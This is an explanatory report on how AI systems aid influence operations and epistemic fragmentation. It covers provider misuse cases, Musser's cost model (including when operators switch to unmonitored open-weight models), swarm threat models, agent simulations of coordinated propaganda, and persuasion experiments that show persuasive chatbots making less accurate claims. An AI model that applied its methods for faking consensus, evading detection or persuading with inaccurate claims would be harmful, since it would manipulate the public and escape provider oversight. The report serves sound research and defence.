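# Influence operations and epistemic fragmentation caused by AI systems

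## What influence operations and epistemic fragmentation are

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience believes or does, usually one that hides who is behind it. Governments, parties and firms have long run such operations. Generative AI systems, which produce text and images on request, now do part of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a single account used Claude, the company's language model, to write for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, and found little sign of engagement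 from real readers.

The sites followed no single political line, so Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence for hire, meaning that it ran influence operations as a commercial service for hidden clients. Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. The agency regularly had Claude rewrite news stories in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. If the sites had found readers, some readers might have changed their minds because of an article that an unseen client had paid for. Readers might also have come away with conflicting accounts of the same event, without knowing that other accounts existed. This second effect would contribute to epistemic fragmentation, in which people lose common access to the same information, so they cannot compare what they have heard and may come to hold incompatible beliefs about the facts.

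### False content and false identities

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads knowingly. The same content is misinformation when people share it in good faith. Finabel (2025), a European military cooperation body, also distinguishes the two by intent. An invented article can therefore be disinformation when an agency posts it and misinformation when a reader who believes it forwards it.

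CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats disinformation campaigns as a covert kind of influence operation that spreads false or misleading information. Other operations deceive people only about who is speaking and how many speakers there are. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019), then head of cybersecurity policy at Facebook, wrote that most of what coordinated campaigns post "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if authentic people had posted it.

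OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. They asked for comic strips based on a regional newspaper's legitimate reporting, and posted them next to links to real news stories. Many Americans sincerely hold the same opinion, but the case for calling this an influence operation rests on the operators' false identities, and would hold even if everything they said about electricity prices were correct. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in this debate, and outsiders cannot inspect the account logs behind its findings.

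Platforms call this kind of deception coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning that accounts work together while misrepresenting who runs them, whether or not what they post is false. Under its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, Meta applies its rules "agnostic of content or ideology" and looks for false identities at the centre of the activity. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* relays Facebook's practical reasons for leaving content aside, which are that operators reuse real people's posts to build an audience and real people unwittingly repost material that operators made. The same article quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who points out that campaigns routinely enlist supporters to post in a coordinated way. This coordination is authentic when, for example, volunteers post a party's slogan under their own names.

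Influence operations and coordinated inauthentic behaviour overlap, but they are not the same. A covert operation can run through a radio station and use no fake accounts, and a ring of fake accounts may exist only to get clicks. Governments have also introduced their own terms. *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), proposed replacing "disinformation" with its title phrase when describing foreign activity. It defined the phrase as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. Counts based on these different terms are not comparable. Finabel cites an EEAS tally of 505 incidents between November 2023 and November 2024, while Gleicher wrote that Facebook took down more than 50 networks in a year.

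Persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do by giving them reasons, evidence or appeals that they can recognise for what they are. Manipulation uses methods that people would object to if they knew about them, such as a false identity, a faked crowd or pressure on a known weakness. The line between the two is blurry, since an advertisement that everybody recognises as one can still play on fear, and many authors do not try to draw it. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) lists "persuasion and manipulation" as a single mechanism of harm. An experiment that measures only how far opinions moved cannot distinguish them either.

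### The chain from content to conduct

An influence operation must complete five steps to change what people do. Someone must produce content, distribute it and get real people to see it. Some of those people must change a belief, and some of them must then act differently, for example by changing their vote, donating or staying at home.

Some invented figures show why the chain matters. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, an operation reaches 1 per cent of them, 2 per cent of those people change their minds, and one in ten of the converts votes differently as a result. That comes to

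10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 200 votes.

If a language model lets the operator write ten times as many articles, the answer is still 200, unless the extra articles find extra readers. If the model makes each article twice as convincing, the answer is 400. (This is a simplification. The steps are not independent, since the people who are easiest to reach may be those who already agree.)

AI most plainly helps with producing content. One operator with a language model can turn out thousands of articles in languages they don't speak. AI can help with distribution too. The operators in OpenAI's data-centre case also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect much more. They describe swarms of AI-run personas that keep stable identities and memories, coordinate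 with one another and adapt to responses, with little human direction. Their claims about the damage swarms could do are conditional projections.

Reaching real people is harder. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a state-backed operation with human staff. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They add that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, so it may not have failed by its own standards. Investigators commonly grade reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spread beyond its own accounts but doesn't measure whether it changed anyone's mind. Anthropic put the French agency's network in Category Two, which means its material appeared on more than one platform but did not spread outside the network.

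AI could improve reach by tailoring messages to each community and testing thousands of variants. But it does not create attention, and in Anthropic's cases the widest real audiences came from state radio and television. An operator can also try to reach people indirectly through chatbots, by filling the web with text in the hope that AI developers will train their models on it. A popular assistant might then repeat the claims to people who would never have visited the operator's sites.

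At the fourth step, changing a belief, AI can answer the specific objection a person has just raised, which a leaflet cannot do. Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. For the last step, they offer mostly conjecture, for example that AI agents might learn from online reactions which voters to mobilise and which to discourage.

### How researchers measure a changed mind

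Most evidence on changed beliefs comes from randomised experiments, and researchers report the results in several units. In an imaginary trial with 2,000 people, researchers randomly assign 1,000 to talk with a chatbot that argues for a new tax and leave the other 1,000 alone. Afterwards everybody rates the tax from 0 to 100.

Suppose 48 per cent of the control group and 51 per cent of the chatbot group end up in favour of the tax. The effect is 3 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. Now suppose the average rating is 50 in the control group and 53 in the chatbot group. That is a shift of 3 points on the scale. Some researchers also call this "percentage points", although it does not mean that 3 people in 100 switched sides. It could mean that everybody became slightly more favourable to the tax.

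A 3-point shift on a 100-point scale is hard to compare with a 0.2-point shift on a 7-point scale. So researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation on the 100-point scale is 25 points, the effect is 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 standard deviations.

People in an experiment do not always take the treatment they are assigned. Suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 ever opened the chatbot. The 3-point difference between the full groups is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, counting those who never received it. If assignment had no effect on the 400 who never opened the chatbot, the average effect on the other 600 was 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5 points. Comparing the 600 with the 400 directly would be a mistake, because people who choose to open a political chatbot probably differ from people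 who don't. The intention-to-treat figure is a better estimate of the effect of offering a tool to a population, while the 5-point figure is a better estimate of the effect of the conversation on people who have it.

The size of a trial also affects what it can detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the 3-point estimate has a margin of sampling error of about 2.2 points either way. With 100 in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, and the trial would usually miss the same true effect. "No detectable effect" can therefore mean either that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it.

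### Two senses of epistemic fragmentation

The term has a narrow sense and a wide one, and writers on AI often move between them without saying so.

The narrow sense of epistemic fragmentation comes from work on online advertising by Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (2021). Readers of a printed newspaper know that everyone who bought it saw the same advertisements. Readers of the online edition don't know what others saw, because the site picks advertisements for each of them. Milano and colleagues use "personal context" to mean who a person is combined with what that person sees. Epistemic fragmentation is the state in which people's personal contexts are hidden from one another. They worry about the loss of oversight, because complaints about harmful advertisements have mostly come from bystanders, who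 can't complain about advertisements they never see. Such bystanders include a financial adviser who spots a fraudulent tax service, or a teacher who objects to an advertisement that preys on teenagers' insecurities.

Epistemic fragmentation differs from a filter bubble, in which a person sees too little that challenges their views. Someone can see varied material and still not know what their neighbours see. Milano and colleagues expected the problem to arise wherever systems filter and personalise information, and *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the idea to automated predictions about individuals in healthcare and insurance. Chatbot conversations seem an even clearer example than advertisements, since each is written for one reader and normally no one else sees it.

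In the wide sense, fragmentation means that groups hold incompatible beliefs about the facts. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, fears that disagreements could become impossible to settle because each side can produce "credible" synthetic evidence for its own version of the world. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but concedes that shared reality may erode if everyone uses a system tuned to their own beliefs. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the most extreme version, in which each pairing of a person with an AI ends up with its own criteria for what counts as true. All three papers argue about what could happen without measuring how far beliefs have diverged.

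Either kind of fragmentation can exist without the other. If a million people privately ask a chatbot when an election takes place and all get the right date, they can't see each other's answers, but they agree on the fact. Two camps may also read each other's newspapers and believe only their own. Researchers can detect narrow fragmentation by examining who can see what, and wide fragmentation by asking people factual questions and comparing their answers. Still, the narrow kind plausibly makes the wide kind harder to repair. Ferrara points out that when operators tailor claims to small segments, communities may not see the same claims, and corrections may miss the people who need them.

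Polarisation and homogenisation are related to epistemic fragmentation but distinct from it. Polarisation is growing distance or hostility between political groups. It can occur even when they agree on the facts, as when two parties accept the same unemployment figure but are hostile to each other over how to respond. Homogenisation runs in the opposite direction to fragmentation, with many people receiving the same narrow set of answers and phrasings. For example, thousands of people may ask for a good novel and get the same five titles. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models and found that they often offered a narrow range of answers where many valid ones existed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled studies in which generative AI improved individuals' output but reduced diversity across people. Homogenisation can still coexist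 with fragmentation in the narrow sense, because people who all get the same five titles in private have no way of noticing it.

General distrust means that people stop accepting evidence, rather than adopting a rival set of facts. For example, a voter might see a genuine video of a minister taking a bribe and dismiss it because anything might be fake. Some experts interviewed for *The Verification Crisis* (2026) used "epistemic fragmentation" for this, the fear that people will "stop believing in the possibility of truth altogether". General distrust needs its own name because the remedy for someone who believes a forgery may well make things worse for someone who already believes nothing.

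### How the two harms connect

An influence operation can fragment an audience on purpose. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that tailor misleading claims to each community's language and loyalties, producing "segmented realities" that keep groups apart. The French agency tried something cruder when it rewrote one story with opposite slants. Operators may instead prefer to push people towards one view, and the same swarms could do this by posting across many communities at once to fake a consensus.

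Fragmentation can in turn make an operation harder to detect. Anthropic detected signs of coordination in the French network when its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Anyone could have compared the articles, because they were public. If a chatbot had made the same claims in thousands of private conversations, only the company running it could have compared them.

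The harms also occur separately. A forged document read out by a national broadcaster is an influence operation, but it doesn't fragment the audience, because everyone hears the same lie. A society could also fragment without an operator, if AI assistants learn their users' preferences and gradually give each user the version of events that user likes best. Investigators would then find no fake accounts to remove and nobody who intended the result.

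## Cost models, agent simulations and the dispute over how much AI changes

Researchers began to forecast how language models would change influence operations before they had many real cases to study. In October 2021 OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and CSET held a workshop for 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues drew on that workshop in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a forecast they called "inherently speculative". They used a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François that separates the actors who run a campaign from their behaviour and the content they post.

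### Actors, behaviour and content

Goldstein and colleagues expected more groups to run influence campaigns because cheaper text would make them easier to afford. They point to a Harvard medical student who used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments for a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell these comments from human ones. Goldstein and colleagues also expected influence-for-hire firms to gain, since a marketing agency has legitimate reasons to hold an account with an AI company.

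On behaviour, they expected operators to make more use of existing tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others, and to adopt new ones, including articles written for each type of reader and chatbots that argue with people one at a time. In one field experiment they cite, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 US state legislators. GPT-3 wrote half of the emails and students wrote the rest. Legislators replied to both kinds equally often on some topics and slightly less often to GPT-3's on others. This suggests that AI text can pass as a constituent's letter, but the experiment did not measure whether the emails changed legislators' minds.

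AI changes content by letting a propagandist who writes clumsy English post fluent English. It can also vary the wording of posts, which makes campaigns harder to detect, because investigators have often found them by spotting the same text pasted across many accounts. Some campaigns still repeat text, and near-identical articles helped Anthropic link the French agency's news sites.

Goldstein and colleagues listed several unknowns, including when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public and whether propagandists would do better to build their own models. ChatGPT's release had settled the first question a few weeks before their report appeared. Micah Musser, a co-author, addressed the second in a separate paper that estimated the cost of writing posts.

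### What a post costs

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) starts with a campaign that uses only human writers. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w ÷ L. Musser took the ranges for w ($1.41 to $9.53) and L (5 to 25) from press reports on Russian operations.

In the AI version, a language model drafts posts and a person reviews them, discarding the bad ones. The cost then depends on five more quantities:

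- α is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post.
- c is the computing cost of a draft.
- p is the share of drafts that are usable.
- λ is the chance, for each draft, that the company running the model detects the misuse.
- P is the cost of each detection, mainly the staff time needed to regain access.

Each draft costs w ÷ (αL) for review, c for computing and an average of λP for detection. The operator needs 1 ÷ p drafts to get one usable post, so

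cost per usable post = (w ÷ (αL) + c + λP) ÷ p.

The midpoints of Musser's ranges are an hourly wage of $5.47, 15 posts an hour, an α of 6, a computing cost of about 1 cent per draft and a detection cost of $6.84. At these values, a human-written post costs $5.47 ÷ 15, or 36.5 cents. If three-quarters of drafts are usable and nobody monitors the model, an AI-drafted post costs (36.5 ÷ 6 + 1) ÷ 0.75, or 9.4 cents.

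| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post |
|---|---|
| Human writers only | 36.5 cents |
| Commercial model, 75% of drafts usable, no monitoring | 9.4 cents |
| Same model, with a 1% chance of detection per draft | 18.6 cents |
| Open-weight model, 70% of drafts usable | 10.1 cents |

Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of values from the ranges instead of relying on midpoints. With 75 per cent of drafts usable, the average saving over 10 million posts was about $3 million, and 95 per cent of the draws fell between $430,000 and $9.4 million. On average, AI became cheaper than human writers once a quarter of its drafts were usable, because reviewing a draft is so much faster than writing one. But this break-even point depends almost entirely on α, the speed of reviewing relative to writing, which Musser had to take from studies of programmers using AI coding tools.

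The last row of the table matters most for monitoring. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, so its maker can't monitor how people use it. If human writers are the only alternative, the commercial provider in this example must detect about 3 per cent of drafts before the operator stops using its model. (Musser's average across the random draws is 4 per cent.) If the open-weight model is available, the operator switches once the commercial one costs more than 10.1 cents a post, which happens at a detection rate of about 0.07 per cent, or one draft in 1,350. Switching costs the operator less than a cent a post. Musser estimates that when the open-weight model is 90 per cent as reliable as the commercial one, and both produce usable drafts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. This limits what restrictions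 on commercial models can achieve on their own.

Musser also found little reason for a government to train a propaganda model from scratch. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million, and spending that much would be economical only for an operator planning more than about 410 million posts. Fine-tuning an existing open-weight model (training it further for a narrow task) might cost $600.

The model covers only the cost of writing posts. Musser notes that running a large network of fake accounts often costs more, and he leaves out any gain in the quality of the posts. The savings are also small for a state. By Musser's count, ten countries had each posted between 2 million and 17 million inauthentic tweets before December 2021, without ChatGPT. A government that wants 10 million posts can afford the $3.6 million to pay human writers. For a campaign of 100,000 posts, AI cuts the cost from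 about $36,000 to $9,000, which might matter more to a local party or a small firm. The model therefore supports the forecast of new actors better than a forecast of much larger state campaigns.

In the midpoint example, the human reviewer accounts for 6 of the 7 cents that each draft costs. Cheaper computing would therefore save little, while removing the reviewer would cut the cost to about a cent. Musser thought most operators would keep a human reviewer, at least with the models of 2023.

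### The swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues consider what happens when the person mostly drops out. Their argument about AI swarms rests on five technical advances.

Unlike older networks of automated accounts, which follow a script, the agents in a swarm can each choose their own words and coordinate by checking in with a central system from time to time. One operator could run thousands of personas this way. Agents can also map who follows whom, work out what each community believes, and win followers there with tailored appeals. They can imitate people well enough to make detectors less effective, since these mostly flag accounts that behave too similarly to be independent.

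The fourth advance is self-improvement. A swarm could post many versions of a message, measure the response and copy the versions that do best, far faster than human staff could. The last is persistence. A persona might chat in a gardening group for a year before mentioning an election, at almost no cost to the operator.

A swarm could combine these abilities to create a false appearance of consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many of their peers seem to accept it. A swarm could place the same claim in several unconnected communities and have its personas like one another's posts. Members of each community would then see agreement that appeared to come from all sides, even if no individual post was false. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a release from a co-author's university, describes this as "the illusion that everyone agrees".

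Schroeder and colleagues argue that a fake consensus also makes groups' judgements worse, because good group judgement depends on people judging independently. Suppose 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a bridge is safe. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copy one source that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time. A swarm can be that single source while looking like many independent people, and real people who repeat its claims make the group look even larger.

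Some of the other harms they describe do not require a mass audience. A swarm could send a journalist thousands of abusive messages, each written to look spontaneous, and drive the journalist out of public life without persuading anyone.

These harms remain projections, and Schroeder and colleagues have no measured case of a full swarm changing public opinion. In an earlier draft, they wrote that language models "remove" the caps that had limited Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, and that an illusion of majority agreement could form "within days". In the version published in *Science*, they write only that AI can help overcome such limits, and they give no timescale for the illusion. They also mention trends that could reduce the harm, including people moving to smaller online communities and to verified news outlets.

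### Simulated campaigns

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can coordinate a campaign. The team, led from the University of Southern California and the University of Naples, built an imitation of X populated with agents running on a language model. In the main experiment, 10 agents acted as operators promoting a candidate and a hashtag. Another 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers ran each condition ten times, then repeated the experiment with 100 operators and 400 ordinary users.

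The study compared three conditions. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also proposed strategies every five rounds, and a separate agent combined the most popular ideas into a plan.

Operators who knew only the goal directed 83 per cent of their re-shares to one another's posts, compared with 96 per cent when they knew their teammates and 95 per cent when they also planned together. Ordinary agents re-shared each operator post an average of 0.75 times in the first condition, 1.02 times in the second and 1.19 times in the third, but they did not comment more often. The operators' audience did not become more diverse either. The 500-agent version showed broadly the same pattern, although the effects took longer to appear.

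*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), the university's announcement, reports that operators who only learned their teammates' names coordinated almost as well as those who also planned together. But the instructions in that condition also told the agents that they "must actively coordinate" and that "Coordination is not optional", so some of the increase in coordination may come from agents following orders. The first condition, in which operators boosted one another without knowing who was on their side, is better evidence of spontaneous coordination.

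The results also give some reason to doubt the claim that swarms will be hard to detect. On a scale where 1 means identical, the operators' posts had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.91, against 0.61 to 0.64 for ordinary agents. However, the researchers had not told the operators to avoid detection, and the simulated platform had no moderators.

The simulation does not show how people would react. Its audience ran on the same model as the operators, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, so it may have been unusually receptive to that model's writing. Each agent received up to 100 recommended posts a round, whereas a person can scroll past a post or close the app. The simulation therefore gave operators attention that a real campaign would have to win. Operators also made up a fifth of the simulated population, a much larger share than in real campaigns.

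Even the measure of success is weak evidence of belief because, as Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, an agent can use a hashtag without endorsing the campaign. In the 2026 version, they advise readers to compare the conditions with one another and not to treat the results as estimates of real-world impact.

Other simulations share the problem. *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) describes an artificial society in which manipulating agents could change the result of an election. *IO Factory* (2026) compares each simulated campaign with a baseline, which should help separate the campaign's effect from ordinary drift in the agents' opinions, but its audience is still synthetic. A useful check would be to simulate Russia's 2016 campaign, which produced no detectable change in real voters, and see whether the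 artificial voters also show none.

### The case for calm, and the replies

In *Misinformation reloaded*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. Their main point is that supply never limited misinformation's reach. False stories were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user consumed very few of them. Most of the consumption comes from a small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. If these people can already find all the misinformation they want, producing more will not attract many new readers.

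This argument is persuasive about fake articles, and Musser's count of pre-ChatGPT tweets supports it, but it is less persuasive about fake people. A swarm's personas join conversations that are already under way, so people encounter them without looking for them. Adding personas can also make a view seem more widely shared, so an operator may gain from a hundredth persona even when a hundredth article would be useless. Measures of misinformation also miss fake personas that say only true things.

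Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that AI does not give people more time to read, and that the cost of reaching them remains a bottleneck. One reply is that an operator needs only a larger share of people's existing attention, which it might win by constantly testing messages. Another is that people who open a chatbot have already decided to give it their attention, so an operator who could influence its answers would not need to attract an audience.

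Both camps can explain why 1 per cent of users saw most of the Russian content in 2016. Schroeder and colleagues attribute it to the reliance on human staff, who were slow and expensive. Simon, Altay and Mercier's account suggests that those users were the ones who wanted such material. The French agency's network fits the second explanation better, since it used AI to produce thousands of articles and still found few real readers. But it was a set of websites and lacked most of the abilities that Schroeder and colleagues attribute to swarms.

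A third argument is that most people get their news from a few familiar outlets, so they may never see an unfamiliar site, however polished it is. Simon, Altay and Mercier add that people are less gullible than the warnings imply, and that AI can also improve reliable journalism. They estimate that, because reliable content is much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation outweighed reliable news. For example, if 2 of every 100 items a person reads are misleading and AI doubles the appeal of those alone, the misleading share rises only to about 4 in 100.

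That calculation describes the average reader, but a small minority can decide a close election. Distrust of a source may also offer only limited protection. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading AI-written article affected their reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Warning people about AI sources beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. The researchers showed participants the article, so the experiments do not test the claim that most people would never come across it. Personas could also become familiar to a community by spending months in it before raising a political subject.

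Simon, Altay and Mercier cite evidence that personalised political advertising has small and inconsistent effects, and add that the models of 2023 held no direct information about individual users. But chatbots, unlike advertisements, can reply to people, and Goldstein and colleagues had identified conversation as a possible new tactic. Simon, Altay and Mercier mention chatbots that befriend people before feeding them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". That was reasonable in 2023, but it leaves their argument weakest on conversation, where AI differs most from earlier propaganda.

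They also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong news media. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not occur. This is evidence against the more dramatic forecasts for that year, but weaker evidence about autonomous swarms, which Schroeder and colleagues describe as a still-emerging threat.

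### Where the predictions differ

The two sides agree that AI makes propaganda cheaper but disagree about how many real people it will reach, so a rise in the number of AI-written posts would not settle the dispute. If human labour was the main limit, operations that automate their work should start to reach larger audiences, including people outside the partisan minority. Output could instead grow tenfold with an audience of about the same size, made up of the same kinds of people, if the limit was demand.

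The swarm argument also implies that people will move towards an opinion as more unfamiliar accounts appear to hold it, even when those accounts offer no new evidence. Simon, Altay and Mercier's view of human judgement implies a much weaker response, especially where people already have firm opinions.

Conversations with chatbots are another way to test the two views. If the alarmed side is right, AI that argues with people individually should change their views clearly more than political advertising does, and the change should last when people use chatbots in ordinary life. Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect small effects in ordinary life, because people ignore most political messages and are hard to persuade when they do pay attention.

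## Survey experiments on how well AI persuades

Survey experiments can test the first half of that prediction, that a chatbot arguing with people individually moves their opinions more than advertising does. Early studies, such as *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, looked at text that people read on their own, while more recent experiments study conversation.

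### The standard design

Most of these experiments are randomised trials in which people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for the statement, while the control group may chat with an AI about something neutral. Participants give a rating before and after the conversation. The first rating makes the estimated effect more precise, since final ratings depend heavily on what people already thought.

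This design tests overt persuasion, in which the AI openly argues for a position on the topic being discussed, but not stealth persuasion, in which an assistant slips arguments into ordinary conversations without telling the user.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three survey experiments in the UK. They tested 19 language models on 707 political statements and collected about 77,000 survey responses and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved ratings by 9.4 points on average.

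Conversation also worked better than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word argument by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people about 3 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States. But its studies were smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of 3 points.

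### What makes a model more persuasive

If larger models were much more persuasive, whoever controlled the largest ones would have a big advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computing used in its initial training, and found that each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points of persuasion. The relationship was clear among open models that the researchers had trained to chat in the same way, but they found no reliable one among commercial models. Grok-3, from xAI, used an estimated 12 times as much computing as GPT-4o, yet it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

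Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves, seems to matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

The researchers also tried to train models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. They got better results by training a scoring model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score.

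Choosing among draft replies added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open models. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

The result for the small model matters for proposals to restrict commercial AI, because an operator can run an open-weight model of that size without any company's permission. But the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o the researchers had trained through OpenAI's commercial service. To avoid commercial AI, an operator would need an open-weight scoring model, which the experiment did not test, and thousands of conversations in which changes of opinion had been measured. These requirements are an obstacle for a small group but probably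 not for a government.

Prompting, or how someone instructs the model, is much easier to change. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

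### Voters in three countries

People's opinions about a policy may be easier to change than their votes. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, recruited more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and had each exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference. The chatbots had a larger effect on people who initially opposed their candidate than on existing supporters.

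The experiment also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points.

Science in Poland, a news service, reports that the American effects were roughly four times as strong as those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. This supports the alarmed side's prediction, but the comparison favours the chatbots because a conversation of several minutes demands much more attention than an advertisement. Nature Asia (2025) also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

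The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections. The figures for those countries compare people who talked to chatbots arguing for opposing sides, so they combine the effects of persuasion in both directions.

| Election | Candidate | Extra share choosing the candidate after talking with the supporting chatbot instead of the opposing one |
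|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 percentage points |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Nawrocki | 6.3 |

Americans may have moved less because they already had firm views of two familiar candidates. Consistent with this explanation, Vargiu and Nai report that in a Massachusetts experiment, conversations with chatbots moved support for a ballot measure on psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Most voters had presumably thought less about that subject than about Trump.

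Some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots had instructions to avoid facts and evidence. These instructions cut the pro-Poilievre chatbot's gain in vote share from 7.2 percentage points to 2.5, but Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in vote choice for the pro-Carney chatbot or either Polish one. Their vote-choice results therefore only partly support the finding that facts are what make the chatbots persuasive.

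### Personalised messages

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added an average of 0.4 points to a chatbot's persuasive effect of 8.5 points, although many warnings about AI persuasion assume that a model will use personal data to find the argument that suits each individual. They tested three methods: giving the chatbot the person's initial rating and reasons, training models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party, and giving the same details to the scoring model that chose replies. No method added more than 1 point.

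Other experiments have also found no clear benefit from personalisation. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing it made no significant difference to how people said they would vote. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

These results show that a personal profile adds little to a conversation. They don't show that responding to the individual is useless, because a chatbot without a profile can still respond to whatever the person types. Personal data could also help an operator decide whom to approach and which subject to raise. The experiments could not measure that benefit because the researchers chose the subject and the participants had already agreed to talk.

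### Persuasiveness and accuracy

A chatbot that persuades people with facts and evidence might leave them better informed if its claims are accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations. The model rated 81 per cent of them as more accurate than not. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

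The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5 in one experiment, the figures were 56 and 70 per cent. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

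Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. A chatbot with these settings made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 per cent of them were inaccurate.

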